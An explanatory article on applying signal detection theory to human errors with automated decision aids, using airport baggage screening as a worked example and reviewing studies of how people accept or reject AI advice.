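# Signal detection theory for analysing errors made with automated decision aids

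## Omissions, commissions and the two quantities of signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a person or a machine decides between two states of the world on uncertain evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces its modern form to the early 1950s, when researchers combined ideas from statistics and psychophysics, the study of how physical events give rise to sensations. David Green and John Swets gave the standard account in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Researchers have since applied the theory to memory, medical diagnosis, industrial inspection and jury verdicts. They also use it to analyse the errors people make with decision aids, which are automated systems that tell a person whether a signal is present, or how probable it is, and leave the decision to the person.

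An airport screener looking at X-ray images of cabin bags is a typical user of an automated decision aid. Detection software also examines each image and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. The signal here is a weapon in the bag, and noise is the state of the world in which the bag holds none. An omission error is missing a signal that the aid also failed to report. The screener makes one by letting through a bag that contains a weapon when the software has drawn no frame. A commission error is acting as if a signal were present because the aid wrongly reported one. The screener makes one by sending a bag for a hand search because the software framed a harmless block of cheese, when the screener would have passed the bag without the frame.

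The terms "omission error" and "commission error" come from research on cockpit automation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes omission errors as failures to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. It describes commission errors as following an aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions for engineers who review nuclear safety documents with AI.

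Skitka's group also measured how often the errors occur. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, some with a monitoring aid and some without. Of 100 events that called for a response, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. Those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for those without the aid.

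Two explanations fit the missed events. Participants with the aid may have watched their gauges less closely, and so become worse at telling an event from an uneventful moment. Or they may have watched as closely as participants without the aid, but taken its silence as a reason to require stronger evidence before pressing a button. Lapses of attention are a real possibility, since participants also had to keep a moving target centred throughout. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, links complacency to this situation, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. But a count of missed events cannot show which explanation is correct.

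### Evidence and a cutoff

Signal detection theory treats the observer's evidence for a signal in each case as a single number. This number varies among signal cases and among noise cases. In baggage screening, for example, some harmless bags look alarming, and some weapons lie edge-on beneath a laptop. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from noise cases follows a normal distribution, and the evidence from signal cases follows another with a higher mean and the same standard deviation. Because the distributions overlap, no rule sorts every case correctly. The observer picks a cutoff and answers "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

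Four outcomes are possible. When a signal is present, the answer "signal" is a hit and the answer "noise" is a miss. When only noise is present, "signal" is a false alarm and "noise" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer calls signals, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of noise cases that the observer calls signals. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F describe performance completely.

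The evidence can be a number rather than a sensation. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman describe tasks in which people can easily read a number but cannot be sure what it means. A height of 5 feet 6 inches might belong to a man or a woman, and a coolant temperature might come from a healthy system or a failing one. They cite a 1971 experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky in which people classified heights as male or female. The participants' sensitivity agreed with the value implied by the two distributions of heights, and their answers supported the idea of a fixed cutoff.

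### Sensitivity, criterion and beta

Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff relative to the point midway between the means. Both follow from H and F in a few lines. Put the zero of the evidence scale at the midpoint and let one unit be one standard deviation. Noise then has a mean of −d'/2, signals have a mean of +d'/2, and the cutoff lies at c. The hit rate is the part of the signal distribution above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the noise distribution above it:

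H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The z transformation runs the other way, from a share to a position on the scale: z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The function NORM.S.INV in Excel computes it, as does qnorm in R. Applying z to both lines gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c, so that

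d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

A d' of 0 means that the observer cannot tell signal from noise. A negative c is liberal, meaning that the observer says "signal" on weak evidence, and a positive c is conservative. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which makes positive values liberal. An analyst should therefore check the convention before comparing results across papers.

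Beta expresses the same cutoff as a likelihood ratio: the height of the signal distribution at the cutoff, divided by the height of the noise distribution there. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of that ratio simplifies neatly:

ln(beta) = 0.5[(c + d'/2)² − (c − d'/2)²] = c × d'

A beta of 1 means no bias towards either answer. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, because beta changes with sensitivity even when the cutoff stays the same distance from the midpoint. A c of 0.5 gives a beta of 2.72 when d' is 2 but only 1.65 when d' is 1. Beta remains useful because the best cutoff for given probabilities and costs is a likelihood ratio.

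According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' measures only sensitivity if both distributions are normal and have equal spread, but not otherwise. Equal spread is the more doubtful assumption, and analysts can test it with confidence ratings but not with simple yes-or-no answers. If the spreads differ, the calculated d' varies with the criterion, so an analyst may mistake a change in criterion for a change in sensitivity.

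### A screener without an aid

For example, a screener with d' = 2 and c = 0 might check 1,000 bags with a weapon and 1,000 without, using no aid. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84.1%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. The screener therefore catches 841 weapons, misses 159, and stops 159 harmless bags.

Wixted uses the same two rates for someone taking a memory test for faces, and compares this person with another who recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. The first person answers 84% of the items correctly and the second 74%, but d' is about 2 for both. The second person's lower score comes from a liberal criterion (c = −1) rather than from worse memory.

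Now suppose the screener has an aid that is right on 90% of signals and 90% of noise cases. These rates are realistic. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) puts current explosives detectors for cabin baggage at 75–90% hits and 6–20% false alarms. The example aid fails to report 100 of the 1,000 weapons and wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 harmless bags. If the screener ignores the aid completely, and the bags it gets wrong are no harder for a person than the rest, the screener will still miss about 16 of the 100 unreported weapons and stop about 16 of the 100 wrongly flagged bags. The 16 misses fit the definition of omission errors and the 16 false alarms look just like commission errors, although the aid had no influence on either.

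Any effect of the aid therefore has to be measured against an unaided baseline, meaning the same people's performance on the same or matched cases without the aid. Skitka had a comparison group for omissions but none for commissions, because by definition only a person with an aid can commit one. But unaided people also raise false alarms, and their false-alarm rate on the same cases would have shown how many of the 3.92 errors to expect without the aid.

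### The same misses from different causes

Suppose that the screener's misses rise from 159 to 309 in 1,000. Lower sensitivity could produce that figure, and so could a stricter criterion.

| Screener | d' | c | beta | Weapons missed, of 1,000 | Harmless bags stopped, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | 2 | 0 | 1 | 159 | 159 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 309 | 309 |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 309 | 67 |

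The last two screeners miss weapons equally often, so a supervisor has to look at their false alarms to distinguish them. The screener with lower sensitivity stops nearly twice as many harmless bags as before, while the one with the stricter criterion stops fewer than half as many.

The difference matters because a remedy for one cause can do harm when the misses have the other cause. A supervisor might tell both screeners to stop more bags until each is back to 159 misses. The screener with the strict criterion would have to return to c = 0, which produces 159 false alarms. The screener with a d' of 1 would have to move to c = −0.5, and would then stop 500 of the 1,000 harmless bags. This second screener needs to get better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, perhaps through training, clearer images or fewer competing tasks.

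Stanislaw and Todorov give two workplace examples. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. The remedies employers adopted for this reason would fail if sensitivity were declining. In the 1940s, radiologists discovered that they classified the same X-rays differently. Different criteria were part of the reason, and radiologists were then told to read all images with a liberal criterion and re-read the positive ones with a conservative criterion.

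### A person and an aid as two detectors

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, extended the theory from one observer to a pair of monitors, one automated and one human, as found on flight decks and in automated factories and power-plant control rooms. The automated monitor alerts the person, who can examine the data and confirm or reject the alert. Sorkin and Woods modelled the pair as two detectors in sequence, each with its own noisy, partly overlapping information about the process. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, is not the best one for the pair, and that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the alarm's setting. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by considering the person's workload when they set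 the alarm.

The same measures apply to the person, the machine and the two together, an advantage of this approach that Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) emphasise in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. The example aid, with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, has a d' of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Working alone, it would outperform the unaided screener.

Someone who sees the output of such an aid before deciding has good reason to move the cutoff. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain that an alarm makes a signal more probable and so calls for a lower cutoff, while the absence of an alarm calls for a higher one. The contingent criterion model describes a person who adjusts the cutoff in this way while their sensitivity stays the same. Even a person who sets both cutoffs perfectly will miss more of the signals that the aid fails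 to report than an unaided person would. Some omission and commission errors therefore occur even when a person uses a good aid well, so these errors alone do not prove carelessness.

The two causes also respond differently to a change in the aid. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, note that the best distance between the two cutoffs, measured in ln(beta), depends only on how diagnostic the aid is, not on the person's own sensitivity or the costs of errors. If omissions come from the criterion, an analyst can therefore work out what a well-adjusted person would do after an upgrade. The more accurate aid fails less often but justifies a wider gap between the cutoffs, so the person is more likely to miss a signal when the aid does fail. No comparable formula exists for a loss of sensitivity, which depends on how much attention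 the person withdraws from the task and may persist after the aid gets worse.

### Human error probability

Risk analysts need such predictions as human error probabilities (HEPs). An HEP is the probability that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. In human reliability analysis, analysts divide an operation into tasks and estimate an HEP for each, allowing for conditions such as time pressure, training and display design. They then enter the HEPs in a model of possible accidents, along with the failure rates of equipment such as pumps and valves.

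The HEP for an unaided screener missing a weapon is 0.16. With an aid, the chance of a miss depends on what the aid reported, so a single figure hides the cases that matter most. Stein asks of nuclear safety review, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" In Skitka's experiment, the probability of missing an event that the aid had failed to announce was about 0.41, against 0.03 for people who had no aid. That aid announced 94% of events, and an analyst can't use the 0.41 alone to work out the HEP for an aid that announces 80% or 99%. The analyst also needs to know the person's sensitivity and how the criterion moves with the aid's accuracy.

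## Choosing what counts as the signal

When software marks a bag, the screener has to judge both whether the bag holds a weapon and whether the software is right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, draw the same distinction for an investigator whose AI system suggests a suspect. The investigator has to ask both "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" Signal detection theory can describe either judgement, but an analyst has to choose one before counting errors, because the same response can be a miss under one choice and a false alarm under the other.

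In scoring by state, the signal is a state of the world, such as a weapon in the bag. The aid's output is a cue that may lead the person to move the cutoff. In scoring by advice, the signal is correct advice. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Sensitivity measures how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person demands before accepting it. Someone who accepts advice readily has a negative c.

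### The eight possible cases

If the aid and the person each give a yes-or-no answer, every case falls into one of eight cells. If screening software draws no frame, that counts as advice to pass the bag.

| Bag | Aid's output | Screener's answer | Scored by state | Scored by advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Frame | "Signal" | Hit | Hit |
| Weapon | Frame | "Noise" | Miss | Miss |
| Weapon | No frame | "Signal" | Hit | Correct rejection |
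| Weapon | No frame | "Noise" | Miss (omission error) | False alarm |
| No weapon | Frame | "Signal" | False alarm (commission error) | False alarm |
| No weapon | Frame | "Noise" | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| No weapon | No frame | "Signal" | False alarm | Miss |
| No weapon | No frame | "Noise" | Correct rejection | Hit |

To score by state, an analyst calculates the hit rate from the four rows with a weapon and the false-alarm rate from the four without one. The analyst can also calculate both rates separately for framed and unframed bags to find the cutoff the screener uses after each output. To score by advice, the analyst calculates the hit rate from the four rows in which the aid is right and the false-alarm rate from the four in which it is wrong. Omission and commission errors then both count as false alarms, so they are combined in a single rate of wrong acceptance.

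This can hide a large difference in safety. Suppose three screeners each check 1,000 bags with a weapon and 1,000 without, using the aid that is right on 90% of each. All three have a d' of 2, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. The first ignores the aid. The second raises the cutoff to c = 1 for bags the aid doesn't frame, and otherwise ignores the aid. The third lowers the cutoff to c = −1 for bags the aid frames, and otherwise ignores it.

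| | Ignores the aid | Trusts only silence | Trusts only frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, of 100 unreported weapons | 16 | 50 | 16 |
| Commission errors, of 100 wrongly framed bags | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| All weapons missed, of 1,000 | 159 | 193 | 36 |
| All harmless bags stopped, of 1,000 | 159 | 36 | 193 |
| Correct advice accepted | 84.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15.9% | 32.9% | 32.9% |

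When responses are scored by advice, a screener who trusts the aid only when it is silent and one who trusts it only when it shows a frame both have a d' of 1.78 and a c of −0.45. However, one misses 193 weapons and the other misses 36.

The screener who ignores the aid still gets a d' of 2 for telling good advice from bad. "Accepting" advice here means giving the same answer as the aid, which happens often because both are usually right. The other two screeners use the aid and have a lower d' for advice, although all three see the bags equally well. A fall in this d' therefore does not show that a screener has become worse at detecting weapons.

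### Compliance and reliance

Separate cutoffs for framed and unframed bags correspond to the distinction in Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) between compliance, which means responding when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which means holding back when the aid is silent. The idea came out of Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a yes-or-no warning. The students partly adjusted to the warning's validity but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the display combined the warning with the image they were judging.

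Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured both responses as movements of the cutoff. Eighty students sorted products into intact and faulty ones by the length of a bar on a screen. Each made 60 decisions alone and then 200 with an aid that showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". For half of the students, 90% of the cues of each colour were correct, which makes their aid almost the same as the example aid here. The formulas are

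compliance = c (unaided) − c (after an alarm)

reliance = c (after silence) − c (unaided)

Compliance and reliance are both positive when the person moves toward the aid's output. The screener who trusts the aid only when it is silent has a compliance of 0 and a reliance of 1, and the screener who trusts it only when it shows a frame has the opposite pattern.

Some researchers use the same names for simple percentages. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* defines compliance as the percentage of alarms after which the participant rejected the bag, and reliance as the percentage of all-clears after which the participant passed it. These percentages are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. The screener who ignores the aid would stop 773 of the 1,000 framed bags and pass 773 of the 1,000 unframed ones, scoring 77% on both measures. If only 1% of bags held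 a weapon, most frames would be wrong, and the same screener's compliance would drop to 22% even though their behaviour hadn't changed. Measuring the cutoff against an unaided baseline avoids both problems.

Scoring by state separates compliance from reliance only if the analyst also splits the cases by the aid's output. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group had no help, three saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and another could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Participants without help were conservative, with an average c of 1.16. In the three groups that saw recommendations, c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, c did not differ significantly from that of the unaided group. d' did not differ significantly between the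 groups.

So the recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present. Comparing overall accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy was similar in all groups. But Benk and Miller calculated c over all recommendations together, so we cannot tell from their result whether people said "present" more easily after the AI had said "present", or became less strict after it had said "absent". If people had complied and relied to the same degree, the two shifts in c could have cancelled out.

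### Errors in the output as the signal

Scoring by advice developed from a question about human oversight of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly require this oversight in high-risk settings, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that it works only if people reliably detect the AI's errors. In their version, the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. For unfairness, the analyst must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs contain the signal.

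Later researchers building on this work sometimes make correct advice the signal instead. The change is harmless if the analyst keeps track of it. Accepting correct advice becomes the hit and accepting wrong advice the false alarm, so the new hit rate is 1 minus the old false alarm rate, and the new false alarm rate is 1 minus the old hit rate. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d' stays the same and c changes sign. A c of 0.5 describes someone reluctant to accept advice if correct advice is the signal, but someone reluctant to report errors if errors are the signal.

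Treating errors as the signal suits written output, because one document can contain many right or wrong statements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) uses this approach in designing a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. Candidates check a draft that contains both unsupported and true statements. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. If the test counted only hits, candidates could score well by distrusting everything, so the design also places surprising but true statements beside the errors. A draft usually contains few errors, so hit rates of 0 or 1 are common and must be corrected before calculating z.

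Peh and colleagues have to plant the errors, and they do so with code after the model has replied, because a current commercial model refused in all five attempts when told to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials. The errors are either unsupported additions or omissions of relevant content. Omissions need separate treatment because a count of statements changed or left alone does not include omitted statements.

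### Acceptance and agreement

A screener who agrees with the aid may have followed it or may have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask for a first answer before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used this procedure. The review's own table has eight rows, one for each combination of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer.

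Ten of the 22 studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance and every one that departs from correct advice as under-reliance, regardless of the person's first answer. Another ten examined cases in which the first answer conflicted with the advice. Their measures were relative AI reliance, which concerns switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, and relative self-reliance, which concerns keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice. Over-reliance in either sense still combines omissions with commissions, because the table records whether an answer is right but not whether a signal is present.

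Counting only conflicts removes mere agreement, but it also changes what d' measures. Suppose a screener with a d' of 2 first answers with the cutoff at 0, then answers again from the same evidence with the cutoff at −1 if the software has drawn a frame and +1 if it has not. Over all cases, this screener accepts 97.7% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives a d' of 2. Among conflicts alone, the screener accepts 86% of correct advice and 41% of wrong advice, and d' is only 1.3. Conflicts over correct advice are harder than average because they are, by definition, cases in which the screener's own evidence was misleading. An analyst should compare a conflict-based d' only with other conflict-based values.

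### Ten datasets scored by advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied scoring by advice to ten existing datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Berger and colleagues wanted to know whether giving people AI advice is the best way to combine human and AI judgements.

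Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The procedure needs a second person's time in 20–49% of cases.

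In the study, people's first answers conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. The AI was right in most of these conflicts, but people switched to its correct answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. If the signal is a correct AI answer and the response is switching to the AI's answer, the hit rate is 0.34 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20.

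Berger and colleagues estimated d' and c for each dataset separately. A rough calculation from the pooled rates gives

d' = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −0.5[z(0.34) + z(0.20)] = −0.5(−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

A d' of 0.43 is low. With a neutral criterion, someone with this sensitivity would accept about 58% of the correct advice and 42% of the wrong advice. A c of 0.63 indicates a strong tendency to stay with one's first answer.

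Berger and colleagues put these quantities into a simple model of accuracy. Let p be the share of cases that a person gets right alone, a the share that the AI gets right, and HR and FAR the hit and false-alarm rates for advice. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, and if person and AI err independently, then

accuracy with advice = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p) × a × HR

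The terms cover cases that the person and the aid both get right, cases in which the person rightly rejects the advice, and cases in which the person rightly accepts it. For the confirmation tree, p replaces both (1 − FAR) and HR, because the second person only has to get the case right. With the pooled HR of 0.34 and FAR of 0.20, the example screener (p = 0.84) would reach 87% with advice from the example aid (a = 0.90), which is worse than the aid alone. The confirmation tree would reach 95%. In the real data, the model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

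Berger and colleagues conclude that people do worse with advice because they cannot discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice and because they use too little of it. Their abstract mentions only discrimination, but the pooled rates suggest that reluctance to use advice matters more. In conflicts between the first person and the AI, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right and in 53% when it was wrong. If we treat these as hit and false-alarm rates, d' is 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of people who received advice, but the criterion is −0.31 instead of 0.63. If people with advice had kept their d' but used the second person's criterion, they would have accepted 70% of the correct advice and 54% of the wrong advice, almost the same as the second person.

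However, the relative importance of the criterion and discrimination varies between tasks. With hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting more advice would have been enough to close the gap. With book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's criterion was already close to neutral, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have helped. Explanations from the AI did not consistently affect either the criterion or discrimination. The confirmation tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, and less accurate in three, all with hotel reviews.

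In six datasets, the same people judged each case before and after seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues could observe who switched. They had to infer acceptance in the other four (the beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews and headlines) by comparing people who judged the cases without advice with different people who had advice. For example, if 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI about a review but only 30% of the advised group did, they took the acceptance rate to be 10/40, or 25%. Where the whole unaided group already agreed with the AI, they set the rate to zero. This counts as rejection even though there was no disagreement to resolve, so it makes people look more conservative.

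Scoring by advice also requires every output to be right or wrong. In the headline dataset, ChatGPT 3.5's output was "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines. Berger and colleagues, like the original researchers, counted "unsure" as wrong, which brought the AI's accuracy down to 52%. But it is unclear what it would mean to accept "unsure" as advice. Scoring by state avoids this problem because "unsure" can be a third cue with its own cutoff.

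The rates of 34% and 80% do not show which kind of mistake people made. A dermatologist who wrongly follows the AI may have missed a melanoma or ordered an unnecessary biopsy, and both count as accepting wrong advice. To compare the two kinds of mistake, Berger and colleagues went back to defining the signal by the state of the world. The confirmation tree detected a larger share of signals than people with advice in all ten datasets, but correctly rejected a larger share of noise cases in only half of them.

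### Which scoring to use

Scoring by state of the world is the right choice when omissions and commissions must be separated, as in a risk analysis where a missed weapon does far more harm than an unnecessary search. Scoring by advice correctness is better for testing whether people can filter advice, for instance when an employer wants to know if human review of an AI's output is worth paying for. It is also more practical when the output is a long document instead of a yes-or-no answer.

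For yes-or-no tasks, analysts can use either definition of the signal if they record the state of the world, the aid's output and the person's answer in every case, along with a first answer if the procedure allows one. Recording only whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it is enough for scoring by advice, but analysts cannot later identify omissions and commissions from those records.

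## Calculating sensitivity and criterion for each output of the aid

An analyst who scores by state can calculate a separate d' and c for each output of the aid. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect an unaided baseline and calculate d' and c from it.
2. Sort the aided cases by the aid's output, for instance into framed and unframed bags.
3. Within each group, calculate the hit rate from the signals and the false-alarm rate from the noise cases.
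4. Convert each pair of rates into d' and c.

The calculation works only because the aid makes mistakes. Among framed bags, the hit rate comes from the weapons that the aid found, and the false-alarm rate from the harmless bags that it wrongly framed. Among unframed bags, the hit rate comes from the weapons that the aid missed, and the false-alarm rate from the harmless bags that it cleared. If the aid were perfect, there would be no harmless bags in the framed group and no weapons in the unframed group, so d' could not be calculated for either.

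### Collecting the baseline

The order of the aided and unaided trials matters because people improve with practice and get tired. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether orange or blue dots were more common in an image. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Some people started with the aided block and others with the unaided one, so practice and fatigue affected both conditions about equally. On unaided trials, a neutral message replaced the aid's verdict to keep the timing the same. Wiczorek and Meyer always put the unaided decisions first, so practice could account for part of any improvement with the aid, although people had trained beforehand.

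Some researchers skip this step. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* reports an experiment in which people braked for hazards, but gives no signal detection measures for the manual condition. The analysis could therefore compare sensitivity under full and partial automation, but not show whether either differed from sensitivity without automation.

The baseline should also reflect which cases the aid gets wrong. A weapon lying edge-on may be hard for both the software and the screener to detect. If so, unframed weapons are harder than average, and d' after silence will be low even if the screener's ability is unchanged. The analyst can allow for this by running the aid on the baseline cases without showing anyone its output, then splitting the baseline by that output, as with the aided cases. Bartlett and McCarley did not need to do this because they drew the aid's evidence at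 random for each image, which made its mistakes unrelated to the image's difficulty.

### The contingent criterion model

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, in which the aid's output changes the person's criterion but not their sensitivity. The person has one d' and two criteria, one after an alarm and one after silence. Substituting each criterion for c in H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c) gives the person's hit and false-alarm rates after that output.

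The performance of person and aid together is a mixture of these rates, weighted by how often the aid gives each output. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), gives the equations:

team hit rate = H(aid) × H(person after alarm) + [1 − H(aid)] × H(person after silence)

team false-alarm rate = F(aid) × F(person after alarm) + [1 − F(aid)] × F(person after silence)

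Team sensitivity is z(team hit rate) − z(team false-alarm rate).

Two formulas in the archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley contain misprints that should be corrected before use. The formula for c has a minus sign instead of a plus sign between z(H) and z(F), so it gives −d'/2 regardless of the criterion. The equation for the team's false-alarm rate uses 1 minus the person's false-alarm rate after silence instead of 1 minus the aid's false-alarm rate. This mistake is easy to overlook because it changes the team's false-alarm rate only from 0.087 to 0.090 in the running example.

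The mixture equations are identities, so they hold for any set of yes-or-no answers, however people reach them. The model also assumes that a single d' underlies all four rates. An analyst can check this assumption by comparing the d' after an alarm, the d' after silence and the unaided d'. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the person's discrimination may have changed, the aid's mistakes may fall on unusual cases, or the person may be deferring to the aid, which lowers d' for a given output without any loss of discrimination.

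### The running example with an aid

Suppose the screener with a d' of 2 now works with the example aid, using a criterion of −0.55 for framed bags and +0.55 for unframed ones. These criteria are realistic, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who also had an unaided d' of about 2, used average criteria of −0.54 and +0.60.

The aid frames 900 of the 1,000 bags with a weapon, and the screener stops Φ(1.55), or 93.9%, of them, which is 845 bags. Of the 100 weapons that the aid misses, the screener catches Φ(0.45), or 67%, and the other 33 are omission errors. The aid also wrongly frames 100 harmless bags, and the screener stops Φ(−0.45), or 33%, of them, which makes 33 commission errors. Of the 900 harmless bags that the aid clears, the screener stops Φ(−1.55), or 6.1%, which is 55 bags.

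In total, the screener catches 912 weapons and stops 88 harmless bags, compared with 841 and 159 without the aid. But the screener misses 33 of the 100 weapons that the aid fails to report, compared with about 16 without the aid. Omission errors have doubled even though the screener sees the bags exactly as well as before.

Working backwards from the counts recovers the screener's sensitivity and criteria:

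| Cases | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framed bags | 845/900 = 0.939 | 33/100 = 0.330 | 2.0 | −0.55 |
| Unframed bags | 67/100 = 0.670 | 55/900 = 0.061 | 2.0 | +0.55 |
| All bags | 912/1,000 = 0.912 | 88/1,000 = 0.088 | 2.71 | 0 |

Analysts often misinterpret the last row. Team sensitivity is 2.71, well above the screener's unaided 2.0, because the final decisions contain the aid's information as well as the screener's. An analyst who compared the two values might conclude that the aid had improved the screener's own sensitivity. The pooled c is just as misleading. It is 0, the same as without the aid, because the two criterion shifts cancel out.

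Team sensitivity also changes whenever the criteria change. With the same d' of 2, a screener who ignored the aid would have a team sensitivity of 2.0, and one who always followed it would have the aid's own value of 2.56. A rise in team sensitivity can even hide a loss of discrimination. Suppose that a second screener's own d' has fallen from 2 to 1.5, perhaps because the frames have made this person less attentive, and that the second screener follows the aid much more closely:

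| | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|
| Own d' | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| c for framed bags | −0.55 | −1.4 |
| c for unframed bags | +0.55 | +1.4 |
| Reported weapons caught, of 900 | 845 | 886 |
| Unreported weapons caught, of 100 | 67 | 26 |
| Omission errors, of 100 | 33 | 74 |
| Commission errors, of 100 | 33 | 74 |
| Cleared harmless bags stopped, of 900 | 55 | 14 |
| All weapons caught, of 1,000 | 912 | 912 |
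| All harmless bags stopped, of 1,000 | 88 | 88 |
| Team sensitivity | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The two screeners have the same totals and so the same team sensitivity, but the second has lost a quarter of their own sensitivity and misses more than twice as many of the weapons that the aid fails to report. This difference is visible only when the results are split by the aid's output.

### Splitting by correctness instead of output

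Some analysts split the aided cases by whether the aid was right. This seems natural, since the question is what happens when the aid fails, but it mixes the two criteria within each group. The group in which the aid is right contains framed weapons, which the screener judges liberally, and unframed harmless bags, which the screener judges strictly. Both criteria favour the correct answer, so d' looks high. When the aid is wrong, both favour the wrong answer, and d' looks low. Under the contingent criterion model,

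d' when the aid is right = own d' + (c after silence − c after alarm)

d' when the aid is wrong = own d' − (c after silence − c after alarm)

For the first screener these come to 3.1 and 0.9, although the screener's own d' is 2 throughout.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found this pattern in 131 people who sorted images, first alone and then, in a later session, with mock AI advice. Average d' was 0.95 alone and 1.83 with advice. The aided value was 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. Peters and Scharlau would have counted reliance as appropriate if d' had risen with correct advice and stayed close to its unaided value with wrong advice. But someone who uses the aid only by moving the criterion cannot meet that standard, because any shift that raises d' when the aid is right lowers it when the aid is wrong.

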